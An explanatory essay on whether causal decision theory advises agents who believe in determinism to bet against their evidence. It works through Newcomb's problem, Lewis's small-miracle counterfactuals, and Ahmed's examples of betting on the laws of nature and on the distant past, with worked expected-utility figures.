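# Can it be rational to act against one's evidence? Causal decision theory for agents who believe in determinism

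## Evidence, choice and determinism: what the problem assumes

According to causal decision theory (CDT), a rational agent chooses the option with the best expected effects, holding fixed her opinions about whatever she cannot influence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* describes it as the prevailing view among philosophers who distinguish it from its main rival, evidential decision theory (EDT). Determinism is the thesis that the complete state of the world at one time, together with the laws of nature, fixes its state at every other time. Since the 1980s, and especially since the philosopher Arif Ahmed's work in 2013, philosophers have discussed examples suggesting that an agent who believes in determinism and follows CDT will sometimes bet against propositions that her evidence strongly supports.

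Williamson and Sandgren (2021) retell one of Ahmed's examples in *Law-Abiding Causal Decision Theory*, roughly as follows. A physicist is finishing a paper on L, a system of deterministic laws. She has strong theoretical arguments for L, many experiments confirm it, and she is almost certain that it is true. In the paper's conclusion, she must either endorse L or deny it, and she cares only about writing the truth. Clearly she should endorse L. Yet on the usual account of what would have happened had she chosen differently, CDT ranks denying L at least as high as endorsing it, however confident she is.

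How causal decision theory reaches this point depends partly on how it defines expected effects and partly on what philosophers of free will have said about doing otherwise in a deterministic world.

### Expected utility, evidential and causal

A credence is a degree of belief between 0 and 1, written Cr. Someone who thinks rain somewhat more likely than not might have Cr(rain) = 0.6. A utility is a number that measures how much an agent values an outcome, and the expected utility of an option is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.

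The weighting must take account of how an act affects the chances of each outcome. In Wolfgang Schwarz's textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, a student wonders whether to study for an exam. If she studies, she has no fun, and she values passing at 1 and failing at −8. If she doesn't study, she has fun, and she values passing at 5 and failing at −2. She reasons that she does better by not studying whether she is going to pass or fail, so she should not study. Her mistake is to ignore the difference that studying makes to her chances of passing. If she is 90% confident of passing if she studies, and 20% confident if she doesn't, then studying has an expected utility of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−8) = 0.1, and not studying has one of 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × (−2) = −0.6.

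Everyone agrees that the student has reasoned badly, but there are two diagnoses. One is that studying is *evidence* that she will pass. The other is that studying helps to *cause* her to pass. In her case both lead to the same advice. EDT generalises the first diagnosis, and its formula, which goes back to Richard Jeffrey's work of 1965, is

V(A) = Σ Cr(S | A) × u(A & S).

Here A is an option, S ranges over the possible states of the world, u gives utilities, and Cr(S | A) is the agent's credence in S given that she does A. V measures how much she would welcome the news that she was going to do A.

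CDT generalises the second. David Lewis gave the best-known version in *Causal decision theory* (1981):

U(A) = Σ Cr(K) × u(A & K).

Each K is a dependency hypothesis, a complete statement of how the things the agent cares about do and do not depend causally on her present choice. For someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella, one hypothesis might be that she will get wet without it and stay dry with it, and another that she will stay dry either way. She does not know which hypothesis is true, and nothing she does now will affect which one is. The formula therefore uses her credence in K without conditioning on A, which implements the instruction to hold fixed her opinions about what she cannot influence. A related requirement, act-state independence, is that the states in a decision problem must be ones that would hold whichever option the agent chose.

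Many causal decision theorists go further and interpret dependency hypotheses as sets of counterfactuals, statements about what would be the case if something, such as the agent's choice, were different. The utility of an option then depends on the agent's credences in claims of the form "if I were to do A, such-and-such would result". Williamson and Sandgren stress that Lewis's formula allows this interpretation but does not require it. Much of the trouble with determinism arises from this step, even though it looks harmless.

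*Confession of a causal decision theorist* (Elga 2021) treats EDT and CDT as members of one family. Both evaluate an option by supposing that the agent takes it and asking how well things go, but they suppose it in different ways. Schwarz's textbook illustrates this with Nazi Germany's attempt to build nuclear weapons. Suppose that the attempt did in fact succeed in 1944. Since we know that Hitler never used such a weapon, we infer that something stopped him, perhaps sabotage. Suppose instead that the attempt *had* succeeded. Then he would probably have used the weapon and might have won the war. EDT supposes options in the first way, as if learning a fact, and CDT supposes them in the second.

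### Newcomb's problem

Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969, is the standard case in which causal and evidential decision theory lead to different choices. A player faces a transparent box holding $1,000 and an opaque box holding either $1 million or nothing. She may take the opaque box alone or take both. A reliable predictor has already guessed what she will do. He put the million in the opaque box if he expected her to take only that box, and left it empty if he expected her to take both.

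| | Million in the opaque box | Opaque box empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Let utility equal money, and let the player be 95% confident that the predictor got her choice right. Then the values under EDT are

V(one box) = 0.95 × 1,000,000 + 0.05 × 0 = 950,000

V(both boxes) = 0.05 × 1,001,000 + 0.95 × 1,000 = 51,000

so she should take one box. For CDT, the contents of the opaque box are outside her influence. Let p be her credence, whatever it is, that the million is there. Then

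U(one box) = 1,000,000p

U(both boxes) = 1,000,000p + 1,000

and taking both is better by $1,000 for every value of p.

One-boxers point out that people who take one box nearly always leave with a million dollars, while people who take both nearly always leave with a thousand. Two-boxers reply that the players who left with a million had a full opaque box in front of them and could have had $1,001,000 by taking both. They also ask what a well-informed friend would advise. A friend who could see into the opaque box would tell the player to take both, whether it was empty or full, and it would be odd for her to refuse advice she knows she would get in either case. Philosophers have not settled the dispute in more than fifty years. It bears on determinism because the two-boxer's argument assumes that the player's choice does not affect the past, even when it is excellent evidence about the past.

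### Deliberating as a determinist

Lewis stated determinism in terms of possible worlds, which are complete ways things could have been. If two worlds obey the same deterministic laws and match in every particular fact at one time, they match at all times. So if the physicist endorses L in a deterministic world, any possible world in which she denies L must either break the laws of the first world or differ from it at every moment of its history.

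Compatibilism about free will is the view that people in a deterministic world can act freely. Ahmed's draft paper *Causal Decision Theory is false* uses the older name "soft determinism" for the belief that the past and the laws of nature determine what an agent does and that she does it freely. He seems to assume little about what "freely" means. If someone is free to do either of two things, there is some point in her deliberating about which to do, and if so, a theory of rational choice ought to have a correct answer for her. This rules out the reply that decision theory doesn't apply to people whose choices the past determines.

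A further question is whether someone can deliberate *rationally* while believing that causes beyond her control determine what she will do. Deliberation compatibilists think she can, and many defend this while granting, at least for the sake of argument, that determinism removes the ability to do otherwise. Peter van Inwagen supports the opposite view with the example of a man in a room who believes that one of its two doors is locked but has no idea which. The man cannot sensibly deliberate about which door to leave by, seemingly because he does not believe he *can* leave by each of them. If rational deliberation requires that belief, and determinism makes it false, the determinist is in the same position as the man in the room.

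The usual answer is that his decision does not explain why one door opens and the other stays shut, whereas a determinist's deliberation over a menu does explain why she orders soup and not salad, even if earlier causes determined that deliberation. Derk Pereboom therefore requires her to believe that if deliberating led her to judge one option best, she would normally take it for that reason. Many accounts also require that she not already believe she will take a particular option, and that all her beliefs be consistent with her taking either. A determinist can meet these conditions, since she may be sure that something determines her choice without knowing which option she will choose.

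Cohen, in *Deliberating in the presence of manipulation*, argues that conditions of this sort are too weak. His character Betty must press one of two buttons. One sends $1,000 to her, and the other sends it to the charity Oxfam. She believes that deterministic manipulation will cause her to press whichever button she presses. She meets the proposed conditions, but Cohen thinks she apparently cannot rationally deliberate about which button to press. He then argues that Betty is not relevantly different from an ordinary determinist. This challenge is real but limited, because Cohen assumes from the start that determinism is incompatible with the ability to do otherwise, and he grants that his conclusion is extremely difficult to defend without this assumption. A compatibilist agent believes or takes seriously that the past determines her choices and still regards herself as free to choose among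 her options, so she will reject the assumption.

A separate question is whether such an agent can have credences about her own choice at all. Isaac Levi held that deliberation crowds out prediction, so that while she is deciding, she has no degree of belief about what she will do. James Joyce disagreed, and added that CDT could work without such credences anyway. Levi's view is a bigger problem for EDT, because EDT uses Cr(S | A), which is standardly defined as Cr(S & A) divided by Cr(A).

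### The consequence argument

The best-known argument against compatibilism about free will is the consequence argument, whose most widely discussed version is van Inwagen's. *No Easy Compatibilism*, an article in the *Journal of the American Philosophical Association*, lays out the steps. Let H describe the whole state of the world at some time before people existed, L be the laws, and A be a true description of something somebody does. "N(X)" means "X is true, and nobody has or ever had any choice about it".

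1. Necessarily, if H and L are both true, then A is true. (This is determinism.)
2. So, necessarily, if H is true, then if L is true, A is true.
3. Nobody has a choice about necessary truths, so N(if H, then if L then A).
4. N(H), because the past is out of our hands.
5. So N(if L then A).
6. N(L), because the laws are out of our hands.
7. So N(A).

Steps 5 and 7 rely on a transfer principle: if nobody has a choice about X, and nobody has a choice about whether X leads to Y, then nobody has a choice about Y. This principle has a known counterexample, and van Inwagen revised the argument to avoid it. But compatibilists have traditionally objected to steps 4 and 6.

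Some compatibilists give up the fixity of the laws. They hold that if the agent had done otherwise, the laws would have been slightly different, and that she was still free to do otherwise. Others give up the fixity of the past, holding that if she had done otherwise, the past would have been different, perhaps all the way back. Both groups are describing what the world would have been like, from the start or from some point on, if she had chosen differently. They do not claim that anyone can change the laws or the past. As the article points out, both replies have a drawback, since most people think the past and the laws of nature limit their options.

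Decision theorists face the same dilemma. In *Decision-making under determinism*, Schwarz explains that CDT asks people to hold fixed whatever is outside their causal control. For the physicist, that includes both the past and the laws. But under determinism, the past and the laws together logically settle what she will do. If she holds both fixed, she cannot consistently imagine choosing differently, as she must to compare her options.

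### Small miracles

Lewis's own answer was to hold nearly all of the past fixed and allow the actual laws to be broken. On his account, a counterfactual "if A were so, C would be so" is true when C holds in the possible worlds most similar to ours in which A holds. Ahmed's draft illustrates this similarity with President Nixon, who does not press the button on his washing machine. The closest worlds in which he presses it match ours exactly until shortly before the time of pressing. Then a small miracle occurs, which is a local breach of the actual laws. Perhaps a neuron fires in Nixon's brain that did not fire in the actual world. That is just enough for him to press the button, and events then follow the actual laws. If his clothes come out clean in all of those worlds, then it is true that they would have come out clean if he had pressed the button.

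The account fits ordinary judgements fairly well. Most people would accept that if they had dropped the cup, it would have broken, but would resist the claim that the early stages of the big bang would also have been different. Some theorists let the past vary instead, to keep the laws fixed, but they have to accept claims of the second kind.

Lewis denied that his view gives ordinary people the power to break laws of nature. Gabriel Uzquiano's lecture notes *Are We Free to Break the Laws?* (also the title of Lewis's paper) explain how he separated two claims. The first is that I was able to act differently, and that some law would have been broken if I had. The second is that I am able to break a law. Someone who throws a stone at a window is able to break the window, because the throw would cause the breakage. If she could throw a stone faster than light, she would be able to break a law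 in the same sense, because her act would cause the law-breaking event. Lewis agreed that nobody has such a power. But if someone who kept her hand down had raised it instead, the miracle would have come before she raised it, and her act would neither have been a miracle nor have caused one. The compatibilist therefore needs only the first claim, which does not imply that anyone has the power to break a law.

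Lewis's reply is a clever defence of free will, and many find it persuasive, but it creates a problem for CDT. The reply depends on distinguishing what an act would *cause* from what would *be the case* if someone performed it, and the counterfactual version of CDT calculates an option's expected effects from what would be the case. If L is true and the physicist endorses it, then on the small-miracle account L would have been false had she denied it. She has no causal influence over L, but a theory that uses only the counterfactual will treat her choice much as if she did. Ahmed argued in *Causal Decision Theory: A Counterexample* (2013) that the objection applies to every existing version of CDT, and that the theory can escape it only through a modification that entails incompatibilism.

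### Two ways of acting against one's evidence

Williamson and Sandgren report the charge that CDT has you "act against your credences". That phrase can mean two things, and much depends on which is meant.

An agent bets against an *unconditional* credence when she cannot causally influence the answer to a question and, at equal stakes, bets on the answer she thinks less likely. She bets against a *conditional* credence when she chooses an option even though she expects to do worse given that she chooses it than given that she chooses another.

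The stakes are specified as equal because people often have good reason to bet on unlikely outcomes when the stakes are unequal. Suppose a gambler thinks a horse has a 10% chance of winning, and a bookmaker offers a profit of $20 on a stake of $1. The bet has an expected value of 0.1 × 20 − 0.9 × 1 = $1.10. She expects the horse to lose, but she is right to back it because a win would bring her far more than a loss would cost. She is not acting against her conditional credences either, since she expects to be $1.10 better off given that she bets than given that she doesn't.

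Insurance works the same way, except that outcomes must be measured in utility rather than money. Suppose a homeowner gives a fire a probability of 0.001. Her utility is 100 if she has no policy and no fire, 0 if she has a fire and no policy, and 99.95 if she is insured, whether or not there is a fire. Going without insurance has an expected utility of 99.9, so buying the policy is slightly better, even though she may well know that the insurer expects to profit from her. She gives up 0.05 if there is no fire and gains 99.95 if there is one, so she is not making an equal bet that her house will burn down. If we ignore careless policyholders, buying a policy is no evidence about fires, so buying also has the higher expected utility when calculated with her conditional credences.

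The requirement that she cannot influence the answer excludes another harmless kind of case. A student who thinks she will probably fail may accept an even bet that she will pass, if she intends the bet to motivate her to study.

Two-boxing in Newcomb's problem goes against only a conditional credence. The player expects $51,000 given that she takes both boxes and $950,000 given that she takes one. But she is not betting on the less likely answer to any question. Taking both boxes brings her an extra $1,000 whether or not the million is there, so it is not a bet on either possibility.

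An agent can also act against her unconditional credence without acting against her conditional credences. Suppose she makes an even bet on whether a predictor foresaw that she would bet "yes". The predictor is right 95% of the time, whichever way people bet. She is inclined towards "no", so she thinks it only 30% likely that he foresaw a "yes". If she bets "yes", she backs the side she now thinks less likely. But she is 95% confident of winning given that she bets "yes", and equally confident given that she bets "no", so her conditional credences give her no reason to prefer either bet.

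Causal decision theorists accepted long ago that it can be rational to act against a conditional credence. Two-boxing does this, so objecting to it on those grounds repeats the old objection from Newcomb's problem. Denying L is different, because a physicist whose credence in L is 0.99 would be taking the 1% side of an even bet on a question that her choice does not influence. (If what she writes is no evidence about L, she also acts against her conditional credences.) The case for two-boxing gives no reason to accept this, and Lewis's formula seems to forbid it. If L and its negation are the dependency hypotheses, and writing the truth has utility 1 and writing a falsehood 0, then endorsing L scores 0.99 and denying it scores 0.01. The formula can give a different verdict only if L and its negation are the wrong states to use. The small-miracle account gives a reason to think they are. On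 that account, if L is true, it would have been false had she chosen the other option, so it fails the test of act-state independence.

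## A bet on the laws of nature

The physicist's choice is an even bet, which she wins by writing the truth. A win has utility 1 and a loss 0.

| | L is true | L is false |
|---|---|---|
| Endorse L | 1 | 0 |
| Deny L | 0 | 1 |

In Elga's version of the case, the agent raises her hand to endorse L, the proposition that certain deterministic regularities are laws of nature and have no exceptions. To rule out easy ways of avoiding the problem, Elga stipulates that her evidence favours L, so her credence in it is above one half, and that she is certain her choice has no causal influence on whether L is true or on the state of the world in the distant past. It then seems obvious that she should endorse L, and Elga notes that this verdict has considerable appeal even to someone who has not yet settled on a decision theory.

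### Why denying never does worse

The argument that CDT permits her to deny L compares two counterfactuals.

- Win-E: if she were to endorse L, she would write the truth.
- Win-D: if she were to deny L, she would write the truth.

Ahmed shows that Win-E entails Win-D, in an argument that Williamson and Sandgren reconstruct step by step. The argument assumes Lewis's account of counterfactuals, on which, if someone had chosen differently, the past would have been the same until a small miracle shortly before the choice. Suppose that Win-E is true. Either the agent will in fact endorse L or she will deny it.

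1. *She endorses L.* What would happen if she endorsed L is then just what does happen, so she writes the truth and L is true. Now consider the closest worlds in which she denies L. They match the actual world in every particular fact until shortly before she writes. If they obeyed L too, they would match it at all times, because L is deterministic, and she would endorse L in them. She doesn't, so L is false in those worlds and her denial is correct there. Win-D is therefore true.

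2. *She denies L.* Since Win-E is true, L holds in the closest worlds in which she endorses it. Those worlds also match the actual world until shortly before she writes. If L held in the actual world as well, they would match it at all times, and she would actually endorse L. She doesn't, so L is actually false. Her denial is therefore correct, and Win-D is again true.

The rest is arithmetic. If one claim entails another, a coherent agent cannot be more confident of the first than of the second. On the counterfactual version of CDT, the utility of each option here is just her credence that she would win by taking it, so

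U(endorse) = Cr(Win-E) ≤ Cr(Win-D) = U(deny).

This derivation does not depend on how confident she is of L, so CDT permits her to deny L even if she is almost certain it is true.

The entailment does not hold in reverse. If L is false and would be false whatever she wrote, denying wins and endorsing loses. McNamara points out in *Causal Decision Theory, Context, and Determinism* that CDT therefore *requires* her to deny L if she gives any credence to the claim that L would be false whatever she did. Anyone even slightly less than certain of L will almost inevitably give that claim some credence. The possible exceptions are odd cases, such as one in which the only breach of L in the whole history of the world is the event in her brain that led to this choice, and L would have held had she chosen differently. *Decision-making under determinism* assumes that in almost all, if not all, situations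 where L is false, it would be false whatever she did.

### How much better denying scores

The numbers below illustrate how CDT works here, but they are invented and do not come from the published discussions. Suppose that the physicist's credence in L is 0.98, that her credence in each choice is 0.5, and that she treats her choice as independent of L. Suppose also that if L is false, it would still be false if she switched her choice. She then has four possibilities to consider.

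| What is actually the case | Credence | If she were to endorse | If she were to deny |
|---|---|---|---|
| L is true and she endorses it | 0.49 | win | win |
| L is true and she denies it | 0.49 | lose | lose |
| L is false and she endorses it | 0.01 | lose | win |
| L is false and she denies it | 0.01 | lose | win |

Adding up the credences in the rows where each option wins gives

U(endorse) = 0.49

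U(deny) = 0.49 + 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.51

so CDT favours denying. EDT uses her credence in L given each choice, which is 0.98 either way, and gives

V(endorse) = 0.98

V(deny) = 0.02.

The difference comes from the top two rows. If L is true, the small-miracle account implies that she would get the same result whichever option she chose. She would be right either way if she is in fact going to endorse L, and wrong either way if she is going to deny it. The possibilities in which L is true therefore cancel out of the comparison, even though they have 98% of her credence. The comparison depends only on the remaining 2%, where L is false and denying it always wins.

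The margin is easy to state in general. As long as L would stay false if she switched,

U(endorse) = Cr(L and she endorses)

U(deny) = Cr(L and she endorses) + Cr(not-L)

and the difference is always Cr(not-L). It does not matter what she expects to do. If she were 90% confident that she would endorse L, the two options would score 0.882 and 0.902, and if she were only 10% confident, they would score 0.098 and 0.118. She therefore cannot reverse the ranking by deliberating until she becomes more confident that she will endorse L.

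A causal decision theorist might find this formula reassuring, because the margin in favour of denying L shrinks as the evidence for L gets stronger. At a credence of 0.999 in L, the margin is a thousandth of the value of being right, and for someone certain of L the two options tie. Perhaps CDT favours the wrong option only slightly, by a margin that any small incentive to endorse L would outweigh.

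But small incentives can also favour denial. Suppose someone offers the physicist a payment worth 0.01 to deny L, so that being right is worth a hundred times as much to her as the money. At a credence of 0.98, CDT now scores denying L at 0.52 and affirming it at 0.49. If she is certain of L, the payment breaks the tie, and CDT requires her to write something she is certain is false. EDT would recommend denial only for a payment above 0.96 in the first case and above 1 in the second. CDT's margin in favour of denial is small because CDT counts the choice as making no difference if L is true, which is what its critics object to. The margin doesn't measure how much she should expect to lose by following the advice.

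### Two causal principles in conflict

In his 2013 paper, Ahmed argues that the case makes CDT violate the principles that motivated it, as well as disagree with common sense. One principle he uses is the *Causal Betting Principle*. In substance, if someone is certain that her choice has no causal influence on whether a proposition is true, and she must bet on or against it at equal stakes, she should bet on the side she thinks more likely. The physicist meets these conditions, so she should endorse L.

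This is a causalist principle, and EDT conflicts with it in some other cases. One is a variant of the earlier bet, in which the agent bets on whether a predictor foresaw a "yes" and thinks that he probably didn't. The predictor is now right about 95% of "yes" bets but only 90% of "no" bets. The principle recommends betting "no", because the prediction is outside her influence and probably was "no". EDT recommends betting "yes", because she is more likely to win given a "yes" bet than given a "no" bet. Ahmed, who defends EDT in his 2014 book *Evidence, Decision and Causality*, does not need the principle to show that EDT gives the right answer about L. He uses it so that causalists cannot dismiss the objection as evidentialist prejudice.

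Ahmed also argues that any theory that deserves to be called causal must accept a principle he calls *Weak Causal Dominance*. The principle applies to an agent whose only options are A and B. Under it, doing A is rational if each possible world in which she does A is at least as good for her as every world in which she does B and all particular facts causally independent of her choice are the same.

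This principle makes it rational to deny L, because there is no pair of matching worlds in which denying does worse than endorsing. In such a pair, she would lose by denying L in one world and win by endorsing it in the other, so L would be true in both. The two worlds would also share a distant past, since that past is causally independent of her choice. But any two worlds that obey L and share a past match at all times, and these would differ in what she writes. The principle does not make endorsing L rational, because two worlds in which L is false can share a past and differ in her choice, and in those worlds denying wins and endorsing loses.

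If both principles are correct, the physicist is required to endorse L, yet it is also rational for her to deny it. A causal decision theorist therefore has to give up one of the principles or find a flaw in how they apply to the case. The phrase "particular facts" leaves out the laws of nature, which are also outside her influence, but adding the laws to what must match doesn't remove the conflict. No two possible worlds obey L, share a past and differ in her choice, so there is still no comparison in which denying does worse. The principle would stop supporting denial if it compared worlds that share their laws but not their pasts, or if it allowed impossible worlds, as Williamson and Sandgren do.

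Weak Causal Dominance does not mention counterfactuals, which suggests that the problem is more fundamental than Lewis's small miracles. Schwarz's later post *Fixing the Past and the Laws (EDC, ch.5)* makes the same point with another argument. The physicist has a "denying past" if the state of the world 10,000 years ago, together with L, entails that she denies L. She cannot influence whether she has one. If she has one and endorses L, L must be false and she is certain to lose, whereas denying L gives her at least a small chance of winning. If she doesn't have one and denies L, L must be false and she is certain to win, whereas if she endorses L she is only likely to win. Either way, she seems better off denying L. This is very close to the two-boxer's reasoning in Newcomb's problem, with the distant past in place of the opaque box.

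Some versions of CDT avoid the bad advice because they give no advice in this case. Brian Skyrms's version evaluates an option using the objective chances of outcomes conditional on that option. If L and the past together rule out an option, its chance is zero, and the usual formula for conditional chances would require dividing by zero. Schwarz reports that Ahmed points out that this theory gives no verdict here. That is a less serious flaw than advising a physicist to deny L, but the theory still fails to recommend endorsing L, which the physicist clearly should do.

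Schwarz is not convinced by Ahmed's related bet on the past, but he regards this case as the real challenge to CDT. McNamara thinks that no plausible decision theory permits such a bet. According to Schwarz, however, James Joyce ends up defending denial in his 2016 review of Ahmed's book. Anyone who defends denial needs to explain why the physicist's high credence in L should not settle the matter. The obvious place to look for an explanation is the assumption that her choice has no influence on the laws.

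### Are the laws partly up to her?

On a *Humean* view, laws of nature are patterns in what happens, and nothing forces events to conform to them. In the best-known form of this view, the laws are the generalisations in whichever true summary of the world's whole history best combines simplicity with informativeness. Future events are part of that history, so what people do later helps determine what the laws are. According to Elga, Adam Bales expressed sympathy in a 2017 doctoral thesis for the idea that, on such a view, a present choice in a deterministic world causally influences which laws hold. If so, the Causal Betting Principle does not apply to the physicist, and her case looks more like that of a student who bets on her own exam result.

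Beebee and Mele's view of free will in *Humean Compatibilism* gives this idea some support. They imagine a scribe who records everything that happens and a pattern expert who works out the laws from the complete record. One entry is that Fred has toast for breakfast, which the laws and the distant past together entail. But until the record is complete, nothing in it guarantees that its past patterns will continue, so on the Humean view nothing stops Fred from eating cake. If he had eaten cake, the laws would have been a bit different, and Beebee and Mele conclude that in this sense the laws are up to him.

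Beebee and Mele do not make the much stronger claim that Fred *causes* the laws to be what they are. They deny that he is free to break a law, and by calling the laws "up to him" they mean that laws are not the kind of thing that can obstruct his freedom. His breakfast is one of the many events that the laws summarise, and an event can be part of a pattern without causing it, just as a rainy day can be part of a wet summer without causing the summer to be wet. A defender could insist that being part of the pattern is influence enough, but the defence would then rest on a relation other than causation, and the defender would need to explain why CDT should take that relation into account.

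The sense in which the laws are up to Fred is also very weak. Beebee and Mele accept that in the same sense he could jump over a town hall or swing his arm faster than light, since the past and logic alone do not rule these out. To distinguish such feats from eating cake, they define a stronger ability. Roughly, someone is able to do something in this sense if she can decide to do it and would do it if she so decided. To test whether she would, they consider the closest world in which she makes that decision, where a small miracle occurs just beforehand. Fred can raise his arm in this sense but can't raise it faster than light. This ability does not give the physicist causal control over L either because, as Lewis argued, her different choice comes after the miracle and so does not cause it.

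The Humean view doesn't weaken the evidence for L either. L covers the future too, so a Humean who is 98% confident of L is at least 98% confident that nothing she is about to do will be an exception to it. If she denies L, she should expect her denial to fit L and to be false.

Finally, Elga's physicist is *certain* that her choice has no causal influence on L. Decision theory evaluates her choice by her beliefs, so even a correct Humean defence would not matter if she had never heard of it or had rejected it. A Humean could reply that no fully rational person would be certain that her choice has no such influence. But for this reply to succeed, the case would have to be impossible for rational agents, and one disputed theory of laws is weak support for so strong a claim. It would also be strange if the physicist had to refute Humeanism before she could rationally endorse her own findings.

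### Counterfactual dependence without causation

Someone could instead accept that the physicist has no causal influence on L but deny that causation is what matters. Christopher Hitchcock (2013) discusses a "non-backtracking counterfactual dependence decision theory", which concerns how things would differ if the agent chose differently and the past were held fixed. Elga suggests that a person might adopt this theory instead of strict CDT. She could then say that L depends counterfactually, but not causally, on what the physicist writes. If so, Elga's stipulation is irrelevant, and the Causal Betting Principle concerns the wrong kind of influence.

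This departs less from CDT than it sounds. *Counterfactual Decision Theory Is Causal Decision Theory* reviews the classic theories that philosophers have defended as CDT and finds that all except Skyrms's are explicitly about counterfactuals. Skyrms himself accepted a counterfactual reformulation of his theory.

Counterfactual dependence also seems a better guide to action than causation in some cases. In a footnote to *Causal Decision Theory is false*, Ahmed imagines an assassin who knows that an equally skilled backup will shoot if and only if he doesn't. His shot would cause the victim's death, but the victim would die even if the assassin held fire. So it seems the assassin should treat the death as fixed when he compares his options. Ahmed concludes that decision theory should arguably ignore causal dependence of this kind.

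The assassin's case involves causation without counterfactual dependence, though, and the bet on L involves the reverse. So the assassin's case doesn't show that an agent should act on counterfactual dependence when she is sure that it has no causal basis. To show how odd this would be, Schwarz imagines a scientist who signals that L is false and has to explain himself to a colleague who signalled that L is true. He says that he believes L, but that L would have been false if he had signalled that it was true, so his signal was bound to be false whatever he did. He adds that she ought to thank him, because her signal would have been false too if he had chosen differently. Schwarz expects the colleague to be unimpressed.

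The laws would depend on many other things in the same way. McNamara discusses Cian Dorr's example of Frank, a philosopher of physics who has spent his career defending a true deterministic law. Frank is debating Nancy, who wrongly thinks the law has isolated exceptions. On the small-miracle account, if anyone had put a glass of water on Frank's lectern, his whole career would have been devoted to a mistake. Dorr and McNamara both find this clearly false. If they are right, L does not depend counterfactually on the physicist's choice either, at least as people would ordinarily understand the claim, and the defence loses its premise. If the claim is true in some technical sense, then in that sense the laws also depend on glasses of water, and it is hard to see why a person should consider that kind of dependence when deciding what to write.

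Ahmed objects more briefly to theories of this general kind that a decision theory based on a non-causal relation doesn't deserve the name "causal". The name matters little, but Schwarz makes a better point about Dorr's theory, on which the distant past, not the laws, depends counterfactually on present choices. Even if the past would have been better had someone acted differently, acting differently would not have caused the improvement, so it is unclear why the improvement should count in favour of doing so. The same question arises about the laws. Even if L would have been false had the physicist denied it, her denial would not have *made* it false, and someone who adopted causal decision theory because she cared about what her actions bring about has no obvious reason to count this in favour of denying L.

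### Laws that survive exceptions

The derivation assumes that if a miracle occurs, L is false. David Braddon-Mitchell argued in *Lossy Laws* (2001) that a system of deterministic laws can hold despite some violations. This would block the argument at its first step. Suppose that L is true and the physicist endorses it. In the closest worlds in which she denies it, a neuron fires in breach of L, but one small breach may not stop L from being the law. If it doesn't, L is still true in those worlds, and she loses by denying it. CDT could then recommend that she endorse L, so a causalist who accepts this view has no bad advice to defend.

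Elga's stipulation rules out this reply. His bet is on the proposition that certain regularities are laws *and* have no exceptions, so a single miracle would make that proposition false, whatever one thinks about laws in general. McNamara also assumes that nothing can violate a law. He acknowledges that some philosophers disagree, but doesn't think their view offers a very promising reply.

One counterargument is that experiments supporting a law cannot rule out a single tiny exception to it somewhere in the history of the universe. If L can be a law despite exceptions, a physicist might reasonably be 98% confident that L is a law but much less confident that it has no exceptions. The bet that causes trouble for CDT would then be on L having no exceptions, which is a stronger claim than the one her experiments most directly support.

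But the case works even if she is not nearly certain. Suppose her credence in the exceptionless version of L is only 0.6 and the other assumptions of the worked example still hold. EDT assigns 0.6 to endorsing and 0.4 to denying. CDT assigns 0.3 to endorsing and 0.7 to denying, so its margin in favour of betting against what she believes grows from 0.02 to 0.4.

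## A bet on whether the past determined your choice

The bet on the laws of nature causes trouble for CDT because the small-miracle account holds the past fixed and allows the laws to differ. Ahmed's other main example is a bet on the past. It appears in *Causal Decision Theory is false* (the draft of his 2014 article *Causal Decision Theory and the Fixity of the Past*) and in his book of the same year, where he calls it Betting on the Past.

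Alice must choose between two bets on P, the proposition that the past determined her to take Bet 2.

| | P is true | P is false |
|---|---|---|
| Bet 1 | wins $10 | loses $1 |
| Bet 2 | wins $1 | loses $10 |

She raises her hand to take Bet 1 and lowers it to take Bet 2. She is certain that the past and the laws determine which she will do, and she regards herself as free to do either. She cares only about the money.

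More exactly, P is the proposition that the state of the world at one moment in the distant past, say Christmas Day in 10 million BC, together with the actual laws of nature, entails that she now lowers her hand. Ahmed words P this way so that its truth depends only on the state of the world at that moment. If that state had been the same but a law had failed later, P would still have its actual truth value.

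### Nine dollars better, and a certain loss

On the small-miracle account, the closest worlds in which Alice raises her hand and the closest worlds in which she lowers it all match the actual world until shortly before she moves. They therefore agree about 10 million BC, and so about P. If P is true, it would be true whichever bet she took, and the same goes if it is false. Let p be her credence in P. Then

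U(Bet 1) = 10p − (1 − p) = 11p − 1

U(Bet 2) = p − 10(1 − p) = 11p − 10

and Bet 1 is better by $9 for every value of p.

But Alice can also work out how each bet will turn out. If she takes Bet 1, the past did not determine her to take Bet 2, so P is false and she loses $1. If she takes Bet 2, the past did determine her to take it, so P is true and she wins $1. Under EDT, Bet 1 is therefore worth −1 and Bet 2 is worth 1. Ahmed finds it so obvious that she should take Bet 2 that he has trouble arguing for it, but he adds that a bookmaker could offer the bets repeatedly and be certain of winning a dollar each time from anyone who follows CDT.

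Both of Alice's bets are on P, and Bet 1 offers better odds. Taking it is like taking Bet 2 and receiving an extra $9, whether P is true or false. So if she follows this advice and takes Bet 1, she does not back the less likely answer to a question, unlike the physicist who denies L. She acts against a conditional credence, because she expects to do worse given that she takes Bet 1, but she doesn't act against her unconditional credence in P.

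Ahmed tries to show that Bet 1 is also a bet against the laws. Let N be the proposition that the actual laws have always held and will hold for the next five minutes. In the worlds CDT considers, Bet 1 loses $1 if N is true and wins $10 if N is false, while Bet 2 wins $1 if N is true and loses $10 if N is false. Bet 1 then looks like a ten-to-one bet that a law is about to fail, which Alice is certain won't happen.

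Newcomb's problem can be redescribed in the same way. If the states are "the predictor is right" and "the predictor is wrong", taking both boxes brings $1,000 in the first and $1,001,000 in the second, so it looks like a bet that the predictor is wrong. Two-boxers reject these states because whether the predictor is right depends on what the player does. N has the same problem on the small-miracle account, since if N is true, it would have been false had Alice chosen the other bet. The cases still differ in that the player's choice helps to cause the prediction to be right or wrong, whereas Alice's choice doesn't cause the laws to hold or fail. But the bets pay out on P, and N matters only because, given N, her choice shows whether P is true.

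### The comparison with Newcomb's problem

This suggests a simple defence of CDT. P corresponds to the million dollars in Newcomb's problem, the extra $9 to the thousand, and the distant past to a predictor who never makes a mistake. Causalists already accept that a player should take both boxes, even though players who do so usually leave with less. If they are right, Bet 1 is right for the same reason, and the example raises no new problem for CDT.

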